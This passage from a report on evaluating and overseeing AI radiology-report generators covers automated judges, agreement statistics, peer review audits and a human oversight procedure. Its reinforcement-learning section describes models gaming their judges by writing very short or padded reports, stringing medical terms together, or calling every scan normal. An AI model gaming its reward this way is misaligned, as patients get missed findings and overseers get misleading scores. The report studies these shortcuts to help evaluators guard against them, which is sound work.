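3. A language model sorts the draft's claims into findings reported, denied and not mentioned.
4. RadRef scores each claim against the probability $I$ from the first two steps:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} I - 0.75 & \text{if the draft reports the finding} \\ 0.25 - I & \text{if the draft denies it} \\ 0 & \text{if the draft doesn't mention it} \end{cases}$$

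5. It gives more weight to findings that are relevant to the examination and to probabilities far from 50%, adds up the results and divides by the best total available for that film.

In one case, the probability of a pleural effusion was 0.80. The radiologist reported it, which scored 0.05 before weighting, and a model's draft left it out, which scored 0. The draft also reported a widening in the middle of the chest, which had a probability of 0.36 and scored −0.39. Both reports correctly listed pneumothorax as absent (probability 0.02), which scored 0.23. The final scores were 0.20 for the radiologist and 0.04 for the draft.

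RadRef checks only whether findings are present, so it can't detect a wrong side or severity. It also gives almost no weight to contested findings, those with a probability near 50%.

Rad-Linter, the checker in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, uses an ordinary image classifier to score nine findings and a small language model to compare the scores with the report. To make both inputs necessary in the test, Rad-Linter's developers took one report that affirmed a finding and one that didn't, and paired each with a high and a low score for that finding. A checker that ignored either the report or the scores would be right half the time. Rad-Linter reached the 98.5% accuracy mentioned earlier on this test, compared with 80.5% for keyword rules.

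But the scores in those pairs came from other patients' films, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the score. If the classifier misses an effusion, Rad-Linter will flag a report that correctly mentions it.

### Measuring agreement with Kendall's tau

Researchers usually validate judges with Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two graders agree on the order of reports. Suppose a radiologist counts 0, 1, 2 and 4 errors in four drafts, and a judge counts 1, 0, 3 and 5. They agree on which draft is worse in five of the six possible pairs and disagree in one, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.40 means agreement on 70% of pairs, and a tau of zero means agreement on 50%, the rate expected by chance.

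Ties are common in practice, so these studies use a version called tau-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_J)(C + D + T_R)}}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs that the judge and the radiologist rank in the same order, $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders, $T_J$ is the number tied only in the judge's grading, and $T_R$ is the number tied only in the radiologist's. Since only the order matters, a judge that doubled every one of the radiologist's error counts would still score 1.

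The table shows RadMatch's results on two test sets. ReXVal contains reports on chest X-rays, and the other contains CT reports on the body, which are longer and harder to grade.

| Errors counted | RadMatch | Same model, asked once for a count | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Body CT, significant errors | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Body CT, all errors | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

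RadMatch's elaborate steps achieve no better agreement than asking the same model a single question, and they do worse on all CT errors, but they provide a count that somebody can check.

The choice of model matters little. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with eight models, and seven of them scored between 0.40 and 0.48 on significant CT errors. An open model that runs on two consumer graphics cards did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. The eighth, a very small medical model, scored only 0.17.

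### What it means to match the experts

Seven models equaled or beat the experts' agreement with one another, but that agreement was only 0.40, a low standard to meet. To make the CT test set, Corbière and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each of 100 reports three times and insert up to seven errors, all meant to be significant. Two radiologists then compared each version with the original. Of the errors they listed, they rated only 29% as significant, and they disagreed much more about whether an error was significant than about whether it was there.

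A steady judge also has an advantage in this comparison. Suppose each expert's grades combine an opinion that all experts share with personal quirks. When two experts are compared, both sets of quirks lower the agreement. When an expert is compared with a judge that has no quirks, only the expert's quirks lower it. If the quirks are independent and everything follows a bell curve, a judge that tracked the shared opinion perfectly would reach a tau of about 0.56 with each expert, though the experts reach only 0.40 with each other. For all CT errors, the same calculation gives the judge a tau of about 0.78.

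On significant errors, these judges predict a radiologist's ranking about as well as a colleague would, perhaps slightly better, but still fall short of what is possible. On all errors, RadMatch is clearly worse than a colleague. The text checker showed a similar pattern. When one of the two senior radiologists marked a report as faulty, the other agreed about 79% of the time. The equivalent figure for Qwen3 and the radiologists' final consensus was 94%, partly because a consensus is less erratic than either radiologist alone.

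None of this shows that a judge is right. The experts who graded the CT reports compared one text with another, so if the original report was wrong about the patient, the experts and the judge would have graded against the same mistake.

Some of the agreement also arises because longer reports contain more errors. Schwartz and colleagues found that on ReXVal, report length alone had a tau of 0.55 with the radiologists' error counts. Jev reached 0.573 and 0.398 on two sets of chest reports, while counting the findings in both reports without comparing them reached 0.288 and 0.261. Jev clearly measures more than length, but its scores overstate how much more.

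Those results for Jev also cover all errors. For significant errors, its agreement was 0.346 and 0.352 on the two sets. On the first set, RadMatch was about equal to Jev on all errors (0.580) but well ahead on significant ones (0.491). A developer who cares about errors that could harm patients should therefore not choose a judge by its agreement on total errors.

Judging from the image is harder. In a test on 100 films, two radiologists independently marked what was missing from a radiologist's report and from a model's draft. The two radiologists' rankings correlated with each other at a tau of 0.386, and RadRef's correlated with theirs at 0.295. When Schwartz and colleagues compared drafts of different films, RadRef ordered 64% of pairs the same way as one radiologist but only 53% the same way as the other. None of the judges that used reference reports did significantly better at detecting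 omissions.

### Errors that judges share

RadMatch treats any finding the reference report doesn't mention as absent. Like other scores based on old reports, it therefore penalizes a draft for including a real finding that the radiologist left out. Khan, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *RadJEPA*, point out that models trained on images paired with reports may inherit such omissions. A judge that relies on similar reports will then reward the model for those omissions.

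Some of the findings counted against a model may be real ones that the radiologists left out, but it is sometimes possible to put a limit on how much this could matter. By RadMatch's count, most CT models made a larger number of significant errors than a fixed report that called everything normal, written without looking at any scan. On two of the CT collections, even in the most favorable case, 43% to 69% of a model's unsupported findings would have to be legitimate for it to tie with the fixed report. Some plainly weren't legitimate, since one model reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the patients whose reference report described a prostate.

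A judge that looks at the image avoids the radiologist's omissions, but it may miss the same things as the model. Suppose a model and its judge each misread 10% of yes-or-no questions about films. If their errors are independent, the judge passes only 10% of the model's errors and catches the rest. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, then by the formula used earlier for two radiologists, both misread 5.5% of the questions, so the judge passes 55% of the model's errors.

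The second judge misses most of the errors, and half of the answers it rejects are right. Yet it would look better than the independent judge if we compared only their pass rates. It would pass 91% of the answers, close to the model's true accuracy of 90%, while the independent judge would pass only 82%. A pass rate close to the model's true accuracy is therefore no evidence that a judge can pick out bad drafts.

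Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for RadRef, but RadRef takes its main image readings from MedGemma, so it is a poor choice for grading MedGemma's drafts. A different model would be safer, though in the tests with erased lesions, commercial models from different companies often reported the same nonexistent findings.

A judge may also read the image correctly but fail to use what it read. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports error rates of 30.5% and 23.5% for two judges that had to penalize answers contradicting an image. The judges saw a contradiction but didn't flag it at least about as often as they failed to see one. They reliably rejected an answer only when its written reasoning was also faulty.

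Part of the reason may be that judges favor detailed answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links their reliance on text to a preference for informative answers. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) cites one test in which giving judges the image raised their accuracy by less than 5%, and another in which the best model scored 75% to 80% while people scored over 90%. Such a judge could give a very high score to a fluent draft that describes an invented nodule in exact detail.

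### Training a model against its judge

Developers also use judges' scores in reinforcement learning. The model writes several drafts for each film, and training makes it more likely to write drafts like those that scored well. The model can then learn to exploit any weakness in the judge.

Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same chest X-ray model with different scores as the reward. One was RadGraph-F1, which compares the medical terms in a draft, and the relations between them, with those in the reference report. Training on RadGraph-F1 improved that score but none of the other measures, and the reports became very short. *REVA-PO* (2026) describes how nonsensical strings of common medical terms can also inflate the score.

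The results were better with RadCliQ, a score that combines several measures. Every measure improved, including GREEN, a language-model judge that wasn't used in the training. GREEN rose from 29.1 to 32.7. Checking with a second judge is a good idea, but GREEN wasn't very independent because it used the same reference reports, so both scores would reward a model for copying the radiologists' omissions. Corbière and colleagues also cite a project in which GREEN rewarded reports that were up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repetition.

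They argue that padding a report doesn't help with RadMatch, because RadMatch counts only errors. That may be true, but their results suggest a different shortcut. On CT scans of the abdomen, no model made fewer significant errors than the fixed normal report. A model trained to minimize RadMatch's count could therefore improve by calling every scan normal, even when the patient has a tumor.

RadRef might similarly reward a model for denying a long list of unlikely conditions. In the case described earlier, denying a pneumothorax added 0.08 to the draft's score after weighting, while wrongly reporting the widened chest lowered it by only 0.02.

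A judge's agreement with radiologists on ordinary drafts won't reveal such shortcuts. Schwartz and colleagues gave several judges an empty report alongside a real draft from a good model. One judge ranked the empty report higher on 1% of films, and another did so on 91%. Yet judges with very different results on this test had agreed with radiologists about equally well. Before using a judge as a reward, developers should test it on reports that are empty, entirely normal, padded or scrambled. After training, they need fresh expert grades, because the drafts have changed and the judge's old error rates may no longer apply.

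### Correcting the average with a few expert labels

An imperfect judge can still help to measure how good a model's drafts are on average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several ways of doing this. In prediction-powered inference, the judge grades all $N$ cases, experts grade a random sample of $n$, and the average difference between them corrects the judge's average:

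$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all cases}} \text{judge} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} (\text{human} - \text{judge})$$

Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 reports, and a radiologist rereads 200 of them, chosen at random (the numbers are invented).

| | Radiologist passes | Radiologist fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
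| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The judge wrongly passed 20 reports and wrongly failed 4, so the average difference is (4 − 20) / 200 = −8 points. The estimate is 90% − 8% = 82%.

The difference is −1 for 20 reports, +1 for 4 and 0 for the other 176, which gives a variance of 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.1136}{200}} = 0.024$$

or 2.4 percentage points. The radiologist's 200 verdicts alone also give 82%, with a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200), or 2.7 points. All that automated grading has achieved as much as having the radiologist reread about 56 more reports.

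The gain comes from correcting for luck in the sample. If the 200 reports had happened to be slightly better than the rest, the judge might have passed 184 of them. If it had made the same 24 mistakes, the radiologist would have passed 168, or 84%. But the judge's higher pass rate in the sample than on the rest would show that the sampled reports were better, and the corrected estimate would still be 82%.

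The gain is small because the judge isn't very good at spotting bad reports. It agrees with the radiologist on 88% of the sample, but largely because both pass most reports. Kappa is only 0.51, and the judge caught 16 of the 36 reports that the radiologist failed. Having the judge grade a million more reports would barely help, since almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 reports that both graded. A better judge would help a lot. For example, if it wrongly passed five of those 200 reports and wrongly failed one, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and the radiologist would have to read about 670 reports to do as well alone.

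A sufficiently bad judge can make the estimate worse than one based on the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend weighting the judge by how well its verdicts track the human ones. In this example the best weight is about 0.7, which reduces the standard error to 2.3 points. An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, adjusts the judge's results using its sensitivity and specificity. It also gives 82%, but its standard error is about 4.3 points, which is larger than that from using the human labels alone.

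To avoid verification bias, the reread reports have to be a random sample, or researchers have to weight each one by its known chance of selection. The method also corrects only the average. About 1,000 of the 9,000 passed reports are probably faulty, but nothing in the calculation shows which. (How far to trust a judge on a particular kind of case is a question for audits.)

### When the expert labels are contested

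The calculation above treats the radiologist's verdict as correct. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) notes that such methods generally assume an expert can assign the true label, and that disagreement among experts can change what the methods estimate.

A radiologist who rereads a report will miss some of its errors. Suppose this one passes 98% of good reports but also 30% of faulty ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the correction, which is the earlier noisy-reference calculation in reverse:

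$$\text{true pass rate} = \frac{0.82 - 0.30}{0.98 - 0.30} = 76\%$$

The standard error also rises, from 2.4 to 3.5 points. Without this correction, rereading more reports would only make the researchers more confident in 82%, which is too high. But the correction depends on the radiologist's own error rates, which nobody knows for contested cases.

Combining several imperfect graders, as in Dawid and Skene's method, doesn't avoid the problem, because it still requires the graders' errors to be independent. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) relaxes this requirement a little by allowing the errors to share a cause, such as the length of a text, if the researchers have recorded that cause and can adjust for it.

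Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, offer a more practical approach with three layers. The automated judge grades every case, ordinary readers grade a random sample, and an expert panel gives the final verdict on a random subset of that sample. Researchers use the panel's verdicts to correct the readers' labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the judge. They can send the panel more of the cases on which the readers disagreed, as long as every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

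The need to review some agreements too is easy to overlook, because settling only the disagreements seems natural. Suppose two radiologists reread 200 reports and agree on 160. The panel reviews all 40 disagreements and a random 40 of the agreements, and among the agreements it finds three reports that both radiologists wrongly passed. Each sampled agreement represents four, so about 12 of the 200 reports have errors that both radiologists missed. Counting these errors lowers the pass rate by about six points, a correction that a panel reviewing only the disagreements would miss.

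Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, not on medical images. It reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the panel's verdicts alone, provided the ordinary labels were informative. They note that for subjective labels, the method estimates the verdict the panel's procedure would give, which may differ from the truth.

The choice of panel can therefore affect the result more than statistical error does. If a strict radiologist would pass 76% of the reports and a lenient one 88%, the 12-point difference is five times the standard error in the example, and rereading the reports will not reduce it. The researchers should then publish both figures, unless a test such as CT can settle the disputed cases.

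## Auditing readers and models in routine use

Expert labels can establish a model's error rate on one batch of reports, but a hospital that uses the model every day also needs to know whether that rate still holds, just as it needs to know whether its radiologists are still reading well. Radiologists have audited one another for decades, but many don't trust the results.

### How RADPEER works

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs RADPEER, the most widely used peer review program in North America. According to ACR's *RADPEER*, radiologists do these reviews during their ordinary work. A radiologist reading a new scan often looks at the patient's earlier scan of the same area and forms an opinion of the earlier report. Scoring that report counts as a peer review.

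The original scale ran from 1 (agreement) to 4 (a missed diagnosis that a radiologist should almost always make). On the current scale, 1 means agreement, 2 an understandable miss and 3 an unacceptable one. The letter "b" marks a miss that matters clinically, so 3b is the worst score.

This method costs little, but it covers only patients who come back for another scan. The reviewer also knows more than the first radiologist did, because the new scan shows what happened next. O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013) point out in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* that radiologists who are short of time skip reviews, probably of the most complex cases.

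A large practice in Edmonton, Canada, tried to fix the last problem by having software pick the cases at random. Its ten radiologists still completed only 76% of their 2,241 assigned reviews, and one of them completed only 26% of those assigned to him or her. They agreed with the earlier report 99.1% of the time and scored 10 of 1,705 cases (0.6%) as clinically significant discrepancies. Other practices had reported rates of 0.2% to 3.0%.

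Rates this low are partly due to the many normal scans in everyday practice, but there is also good evidence of under-reporting. At another hospital, reviewers criticized some reports in their written comments even though they had scored them as full agreement. Within a single institution, some reviewers never gave a score of 2, while others gave it to 7.3% of reports.

The Edmonton reviewers also found nothing to dispute in 385 mammograms. In the English trial of reading order, two readers disagreed about recall on roughly 3.5% of mammograms. At that rate, there would have been about 13 disagreements in Edmonton. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Reluctance to criticize colleagues may explain some of it. But the reviewers could also see the next mammogram, and if the breast still looked normal, they had little reason to fault the earlier report.

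When reviewers do report a serious discrepancy, colleagues often don't share their view. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a study in which several specialists rescored 25 such cases, with kappas of only 0.11 to 0.20. Serious discrepancies are also expensive to find. At rates of 0.2% to 0.8%, a department has to review 125 to 500 cases to find one. (O'Keeffe and colleagues give the upper figure as 200, but 0.2% is one in 500.)

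### When the reviewer is wrong

An audit can also make readers look worse than they are. Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, simulated 100 radiologists who graded an abnormality on a three-step scale and were wrong 17% of the time. The reviewers were about as accurate as the radiologists they reviewed. Counting every disagreement as the first radiologist's error gave an average error rate of about 26%, because some of the disagreements were the reviewer's mistakes. Majority verdicts from three reviewers still overstated the error rate by about 3 percentage points.

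Äijö and colleagues propose having three reviewers read a sample of 300 cases and using their agreement to estimate how often each kind of disagreement between the first radiologist and a reviewer is a real error. For example, when the first radiologist reported grade 0 and the reviewer grade 1, the reviewer was right 60% of the time, the first radiologist 34% and neither 6%. The remaining cases are each reviewed once, and any with this disagreement count as 0.66 of an error. In a simulation, this brought the average estimate to within 1 point of the truth with the same total number of reviews. But the simulated radiologists had no shared blind spots, so the method would probably be less accurate with real ones.

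Peer review can understate error rates when reviewers are lenient and overstate them when reviewers mark correct readings as errors. A department that knows only the final percentage can't tell which effect is larger.

### From scoring to peer learning

Many departments have stopped trying to calculate error rates for individual radiologists. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* notes that scoring very rarely identified a poor performer and discouraged people from reporting errors. In peer learning, radiologists instead submit cases others could learn from, and the department discusses them without assigning scores or blame.

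*Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* describes a department where submissions rose from 3 discrepancies a month to 36 "learning opportunities". Most of the increase came from more radiologists taking part, 35 a month instead of 5. Submissions per participant rose only from 0.6 to about 1. The two counts also cover different things, since learning opportunities can include good work. In the program that *Peer learning in emergency radiology* describes, 17% of the cases chosen for discussion were "great calls".

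*Current State of Peer Learning in Radiology* (Sharpe, Tarrant and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 53% of respondents used peer learning. Only 6% of the radiologists contacted replied, and enthusiasts for peer learning were probably more likely to do so.

Peer learning is better than scoring at uncovering errors, but it can't show how common they are, because people choose which cases to submit. A department that also wants to measure how often errors occur needs a random sample as well. The ACR is preparing a replacement for RADPEER, called RADPEER QI, that combines peer review with peer learning. It is unclear whether either approach makes radiologists more accurate. *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes* (2015) concludes that the overall prevalence of radiologists' errors does not appear to have changed since the 1960s.

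### Interval cancers

Peer review can't find an abnormality that the reviewer also misses. Breast screening programs can also look for misses when a woman is diagnosed with cancer between screenings, by checking whether the cancer was visible on her last mammogram.

The main difficulty in reviewing mammograms taken before a cancer was diagnosed is hindsight, since reviewers find far more signs of cancer when they know where it later appeared. A program can reduce this bias by mixing these mammograms with normal ones and having reviewers read them all blind. Some interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, will not have been visible on the earlier mammogram, so an interval cancer alone is not evidence of an error.

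Interval cancers are also too rare to judge individual radiologists by. At the rate in the standard-reading group of the MASAI trial, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would have about nine, and chance alone could easily move that number to between 4 and 15. The results arrive a year or more late, by which time a hospital may have replaced the model it wanted to audit.

Äijö and colleagues note that most of radiology has no comparable follow-up test. For chest films, a hospital could look for patients who had a CT scan within a day or so and check what the film's report missed. But the miss rate found this way might not apply to patients who had only the film.

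### Known answers and planted cases

An auditor who can't wait for outcomes can use old cases whose outcomes are known. Britain's PERFORMS scheme gives people who read screening mammograms the same sets of difficult cases and shows them how they compare with their colleagues. Because everyone reads the same cases, differences in patients can't explain differences in scores.

Chance can still affect a reader's score on a test set. If a set contains 20 cancers, a reader who finds 80% of such cancers in the long run could easily find as few as 12 in one set or 19 in another. Readers also know that they are taking a test with many cancers in it. The mammographers in Boston missed far fewer cancers under such conditions than in the clinic, so a good test score may be a poor guide to everyday vigilance.

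A hospital could audit the people who check a VLM's drafts by planting cases in their normal workload, as Evans and colleagues did. It would insert a false finding into some drafts or delete a real one, and the software would have to correct these drafts before they reached a patient's record. The hospital could then measure how many errors a reviewer catches, which it cannot learn by reviewing ordinary reports. The audit is less informative when the planted errors are less realistic, and an inserted sentence about a nonexistent fracture may be much easier to catch than a missing nodule.

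A model doesn't get tired or try harder on a test, but its developer may have trained it on the test cases. Known-answer sets for models therefore have to stay secret, and the auditor should replace them regularly.

### Models on the RADPEER scale

Lim and colleagues used RADPEER to compare five VLMs with radiologists on chest films from 478 patients at an emergency department in Seoul. For each film, three chest radiologists scored the original report and one from each model, in random order and without knowing who or what had written them. The reviewers had the film but not the CT scan. The percentages below are shares of all their ratings.

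| Source of report | Score of 3b | Acceptable as is or with minor changes | Contains information a single frontal film can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

On films that residents had reported, reviewers gave a 3b to 5.6% of AIRead's reports and 13.3% of the residents'. On films that board-certified radiologists had reported, the figures were 4.4% and 15.8%. The certified radiologists' higher rate may reflect their workload, because their films date from a strike by junior doctors, when they were covering the emergency department on top of their usual work.

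AIRead's result is impressive, but it doesn't prove that AIRead reads films better than radiologists do. In a separate comparison with same-day CT, AIRead found 78% of lung opacities and the radiologists found 61%, but its specificity was 71% and theirs was 85%. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, these are two points on practically the same ROC curve. The same is nearly true for pleural effusion. AIRead was clearly better at detecting enlarged hearts and slightly worse at detecting nodules. Much of its advantage may therefore come from reporting more findings. The radiologists' reports had a median length of five words and AIRead's had ten, so the radiologists may have seen some findings that they didn't write down. At least one author is affiliated with Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead.

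The last column of the table includes only invented findings that a frontal film could not have shown, so it leaves out false reports of an effusion, for example. The comparison with CT is a better guide to false findings. Among patients with no effusion on CT, MedGemma reported one in 25%, AIRead in 8% and the radiologists in 2.5%.

Radiologists' reports received a 3b in 13.9% of ratings in Seoul, while the Edmonton reviewers found a significant discrepancy in 0.6% of reports. The Seoul patients were sicker, and the reviewers there graded anonymous reports by strangers rather than reports by colleagues. They also scored six reports on each film, so a finding mentioned in one report could alert them that another had left it out. A hospital that compared AIRead's 5.3% with its own peer review rate would wrongly conclude that AIRead was several times worse than its radiologists. The comparison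 is fair only if the same reviewers grade both under the same conditions.

### The same model at three institutions

A model that does well at one hospital may do badly at another. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, tested three models (MedGemma, CheXagent and LLaVA-Med) on chest X-rays from three institutions. The MIMIC-CXR images come from very sick patients at an American academic hospital, the OpenI images from American outpatients, and the PadChest images from a Spanish hospital. The researchers asked about six findings, both in a single request covering all six and in separate yes-or-no questions. They compared the more than 345,000 resulting predictions with labels that software had extracted from the original reports.

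On MIMIC-CXR, CheXagent missed 8% to 44% of cases, depending on the finding. On PadChest, it missed every case of five findings and 89% of enlarged hearts. When asked for a statement on every finding, MedGemma did not report any finding as present in 21,862 judgments on PadChest. LLaVA-Med also never reported a finding when asked this way, but it always reported the finding when asked a yes-or-no question.

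Overall agreement with the labels can hide such failures. At OpenI and PadChest, no finding was present in more than 9.7% of films, so even a model that never reported a finding would agree with the labels more than 90% of the time. Based on its agreement at the other institutions, one model would have been expected to reach 97.0% at a new one, but it reached 60.2%.

Yu and colleagues therefore tested ways to estimate agreement from 25 to 200 local labels. They made a separate estimate for each cell, meaning one finding and one answer at one institution, such as "effusion present" at PadChest. A cell may contain only a few labels, so one of the best methods, the Beta-Binomial, combines them with results from other cells:

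$$\text{estimate} = \frac{y + \mu\kappa}{n + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{v} - 1$$

Here $y$ of the $n$ local judgments agree with the label, $\mu$ is the average agreement across all cells, mostly from other institutions, and $v$ is the variance of agreement between cells. (Yu and colleagues don't let $\kappa$ fall below 1.)

Suppose average agreement is 90% and the variance is 0.01, so cells typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points. Then $\kappa$ = 0.09 / 0.01 − 1 = 8. A hospital checks 12 films on which the model reported an effusion, and the label agrees on 6. The estimate is (6 + 7.2) / (12 + 8) = 66%, between the local 50% and the general 90%. The other cells count as much as eight extra films would. If the hospital checks 60 films and the label agrees on 30, the estimate drops to 55%, because the local evidence now outweighs the rest. (These numbers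 are invented.)

With 12 films, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 84%, and may still be too narrow. When Yu and colleagues used the method to predict how many of the remaining judgments in a cell would agree, their 95% intervals contained the true number only 87.0% of the time. Coverage was 78.2% at MIMIC-CXR, the hardest institution, and 82.0% for judgments that a finding was present.

A simple model fitted only to the local labels did about as well as the Beta-Binomial, and a procedure that chose among seven methods did worse than either. Most of the benefit of relying on local counts came from one dataset, MIMIC-CXR, so three institutions are too few to establish a best method. It is safer to conclude that a hospital should collect its own labels and not expect much from complex methods that borrow information from elsewhere.

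The labels are a weak point. A doctoral researcher in medical imaging read 150 of the films without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the labels only moderately (kappa 0.502). In MIMIC-CXR, the labeling software often recorded a finding as uncertain or unmentioned, and Yu and colleagues had to exclude those judgments. This left 3,912 of MedGemma's 18,547 judgments. The excluded judgments, nearly four-fifths of the total, included those on findings that the original radiologist had been unsure about. This kind of audit can detect a model that has stopped working, but it reveals little about contested cases.

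### How many reports to check

Suppose an auditor checks $n$ randomly chosen reports and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 error-free reports, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

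The 1% limit assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor catches only 80% of errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1% / 0.8, or about 1.25%. Lowering the limit to 1% again takes about 375 clean reports instead of 300. Planting errors gives an estimate of the catch rate, but the estimate is uncertain. If the auditor catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be as low as 66%, which raises the limit for 300 clean reports to about 1.5%.

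Requiring an audit with no errors also means rejecting many good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 300 reports. If the auditor finds one error in 300, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%, and if there are two, to 2.1%. A hospital that wants to approve a model with an error rate of 0.5% and reject one with 1% therefore needs a much larger sample and should decide in advance how many errors it will accept.

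The limit also applies only to reports as a whole. If one film in 100 shows a pneumothorax, 300 reports will include about three. Lingshu missed all nine pneumothoraces in Seoul, a failure that might barely show up in a small random sample. To show that a model misses less than 1% of pneumothoraces, an auditor would need 300 films that have one, which means searching about 30,000. Checking extra films on which a dangerous finding is likely makes sense, as long as the auditor weights them correctly when calculating the overall rate. A hospital with an automated judge can use the same expert labels to correct the judge's average.

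### Monitoring between audits

Formal oversight of AI in radiology departments is only beginning. On December 1, 2026, the ACR announced an accreditation program for facilities that use AI, with ten pilot sites due to start in early 2027. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that facilities will have to keep an inventory of their AI tools, and that the ACR will assess their local acceptance testing and continuous monitoring. The program will cover some software that the FDA doesn't regulate as a medical device. The ACR also runs a registry, Assess-AI, which collects AI results from hospitals and compares them with radiologists' reports. These comparisons can show that one hospital's results differ from the others', but they can't detect errors that the model shares with the radiologists.

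Companies offer monitoring too. Imaging Technology News' *Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks how Lunit's own mammography software performs at each site. Such monitoring is useful, but a hospital shouldn't rely on the seller alone to judge the product.

Speed is easier to monitor than accuracy. The radiologist Nina Kottler, drawing on eight million reports, says AI drafts improved efficiency by 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays (Hall 2026, in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*). Radiologists could also achieve such gains by checking the drafts less carefully.

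A hospital can detect some failures without expert labels by counting how often a model reports each finding. At PadChest, this would have exposed MedGemma's failure to report findings within days. Suppose a model usually reports an effusion on 10% of films, and in one week of 1,000 films it reports one on 6%. Chance would almost never produce such a drop, so somebody should look into it. The cause may be a new scanner, a software fault, or fewer sick patients that week.

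Yu and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the model, the institution or the format of the question changes. Another audit should also follow a new scanner, a different mix of patients, or a sudden change in how often the model reports a finding or how often radiologists edit its drafts. A single serious error deserves investigation and may create legal duties, but it is weak evidence that the overall error rate has risen.

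Frequent audits would take a lot of time. If a hospital group uses a model for both X-rays and CT at three sites, and the developer updates it twice a year, auditing 300 reports for each type of scan at each site after every update means checking 3,600 reports a year. At five minutes each, that is 300 hours. It is quicker to start by running the old and new versions on the same recent films. A radiologist then needs to read only the films on which the two versions' findings differ, because the update can't change the number of errors on the others.

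## Designing the whole oversight procedure, in radiology and beyond

An audit measures how often a model errs, but a hospital also has to decide who looks at each report on the day the model drafts it. The procedure below is for a VLM that drafts chest X-ray reports. Nobody seems to have tested it as a whole, though some evidence supports most of its parts.

### One procedure, step by step

1. Software saves each draft before anyone opens it, along with the model's version and everything the model received, because a later version may describe the same film differently.
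2. An automated judge checks every draft against the film. It comes from a different developer than the model, since a judge built on the same model would pass many of the same mistakes.
3. Radiologists read some films blind, recording their findings before the draft appears, because a draft makes people less likely to notice what it leaves out. These are the films whose drafts the judge flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. The worklist doesn't show which are which, because a flag is also a kind of advice.
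4. For all other films, the radiologist who signs the report looks at the film before the draft, because an omitted finding leaves nothing in the text to correct.
5. If a blind reading and a draft differ in a way that could change treatment, a second radiologist decides. This arbiter sees both answers but not where they came from, so that neither a colleague's seniority nor suspicion of the machine settles the matter.
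6. If the arbiter can't decide, more opinions probably won't help. The arbiter orders another test if one would settle the question. If the film simply doesn't contain the answer, the report says so. If the dispute is about where a category begins, the report gives both readings and the department writes a definition for next time.
7. The log keeps the draft, the judge's verdict, each radiologist's first answer and the reason for the final one, because opinions that lose at arbitration are sometimes right.
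8. Any radiologist may ignore a draft, and one named doctor may withdraw the model for a finding, a type of examination or altogether. This doctor shouldn't also be responsible for the savings, which are visible every day when missed findings are not. The hospital writes down in advance which error rates trigger withdrawal, because excuses are easy to find afterward.

*Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) recommends that trainees follow the order in step 3 and interpret an image before seeing the AI's assessment. Wu worries about "never-skilling", in which trainees who always have AI never develop certain abilities. This also matters for step 8, because a hospital can withdraw a model only if it still has enough people who can read films without it.

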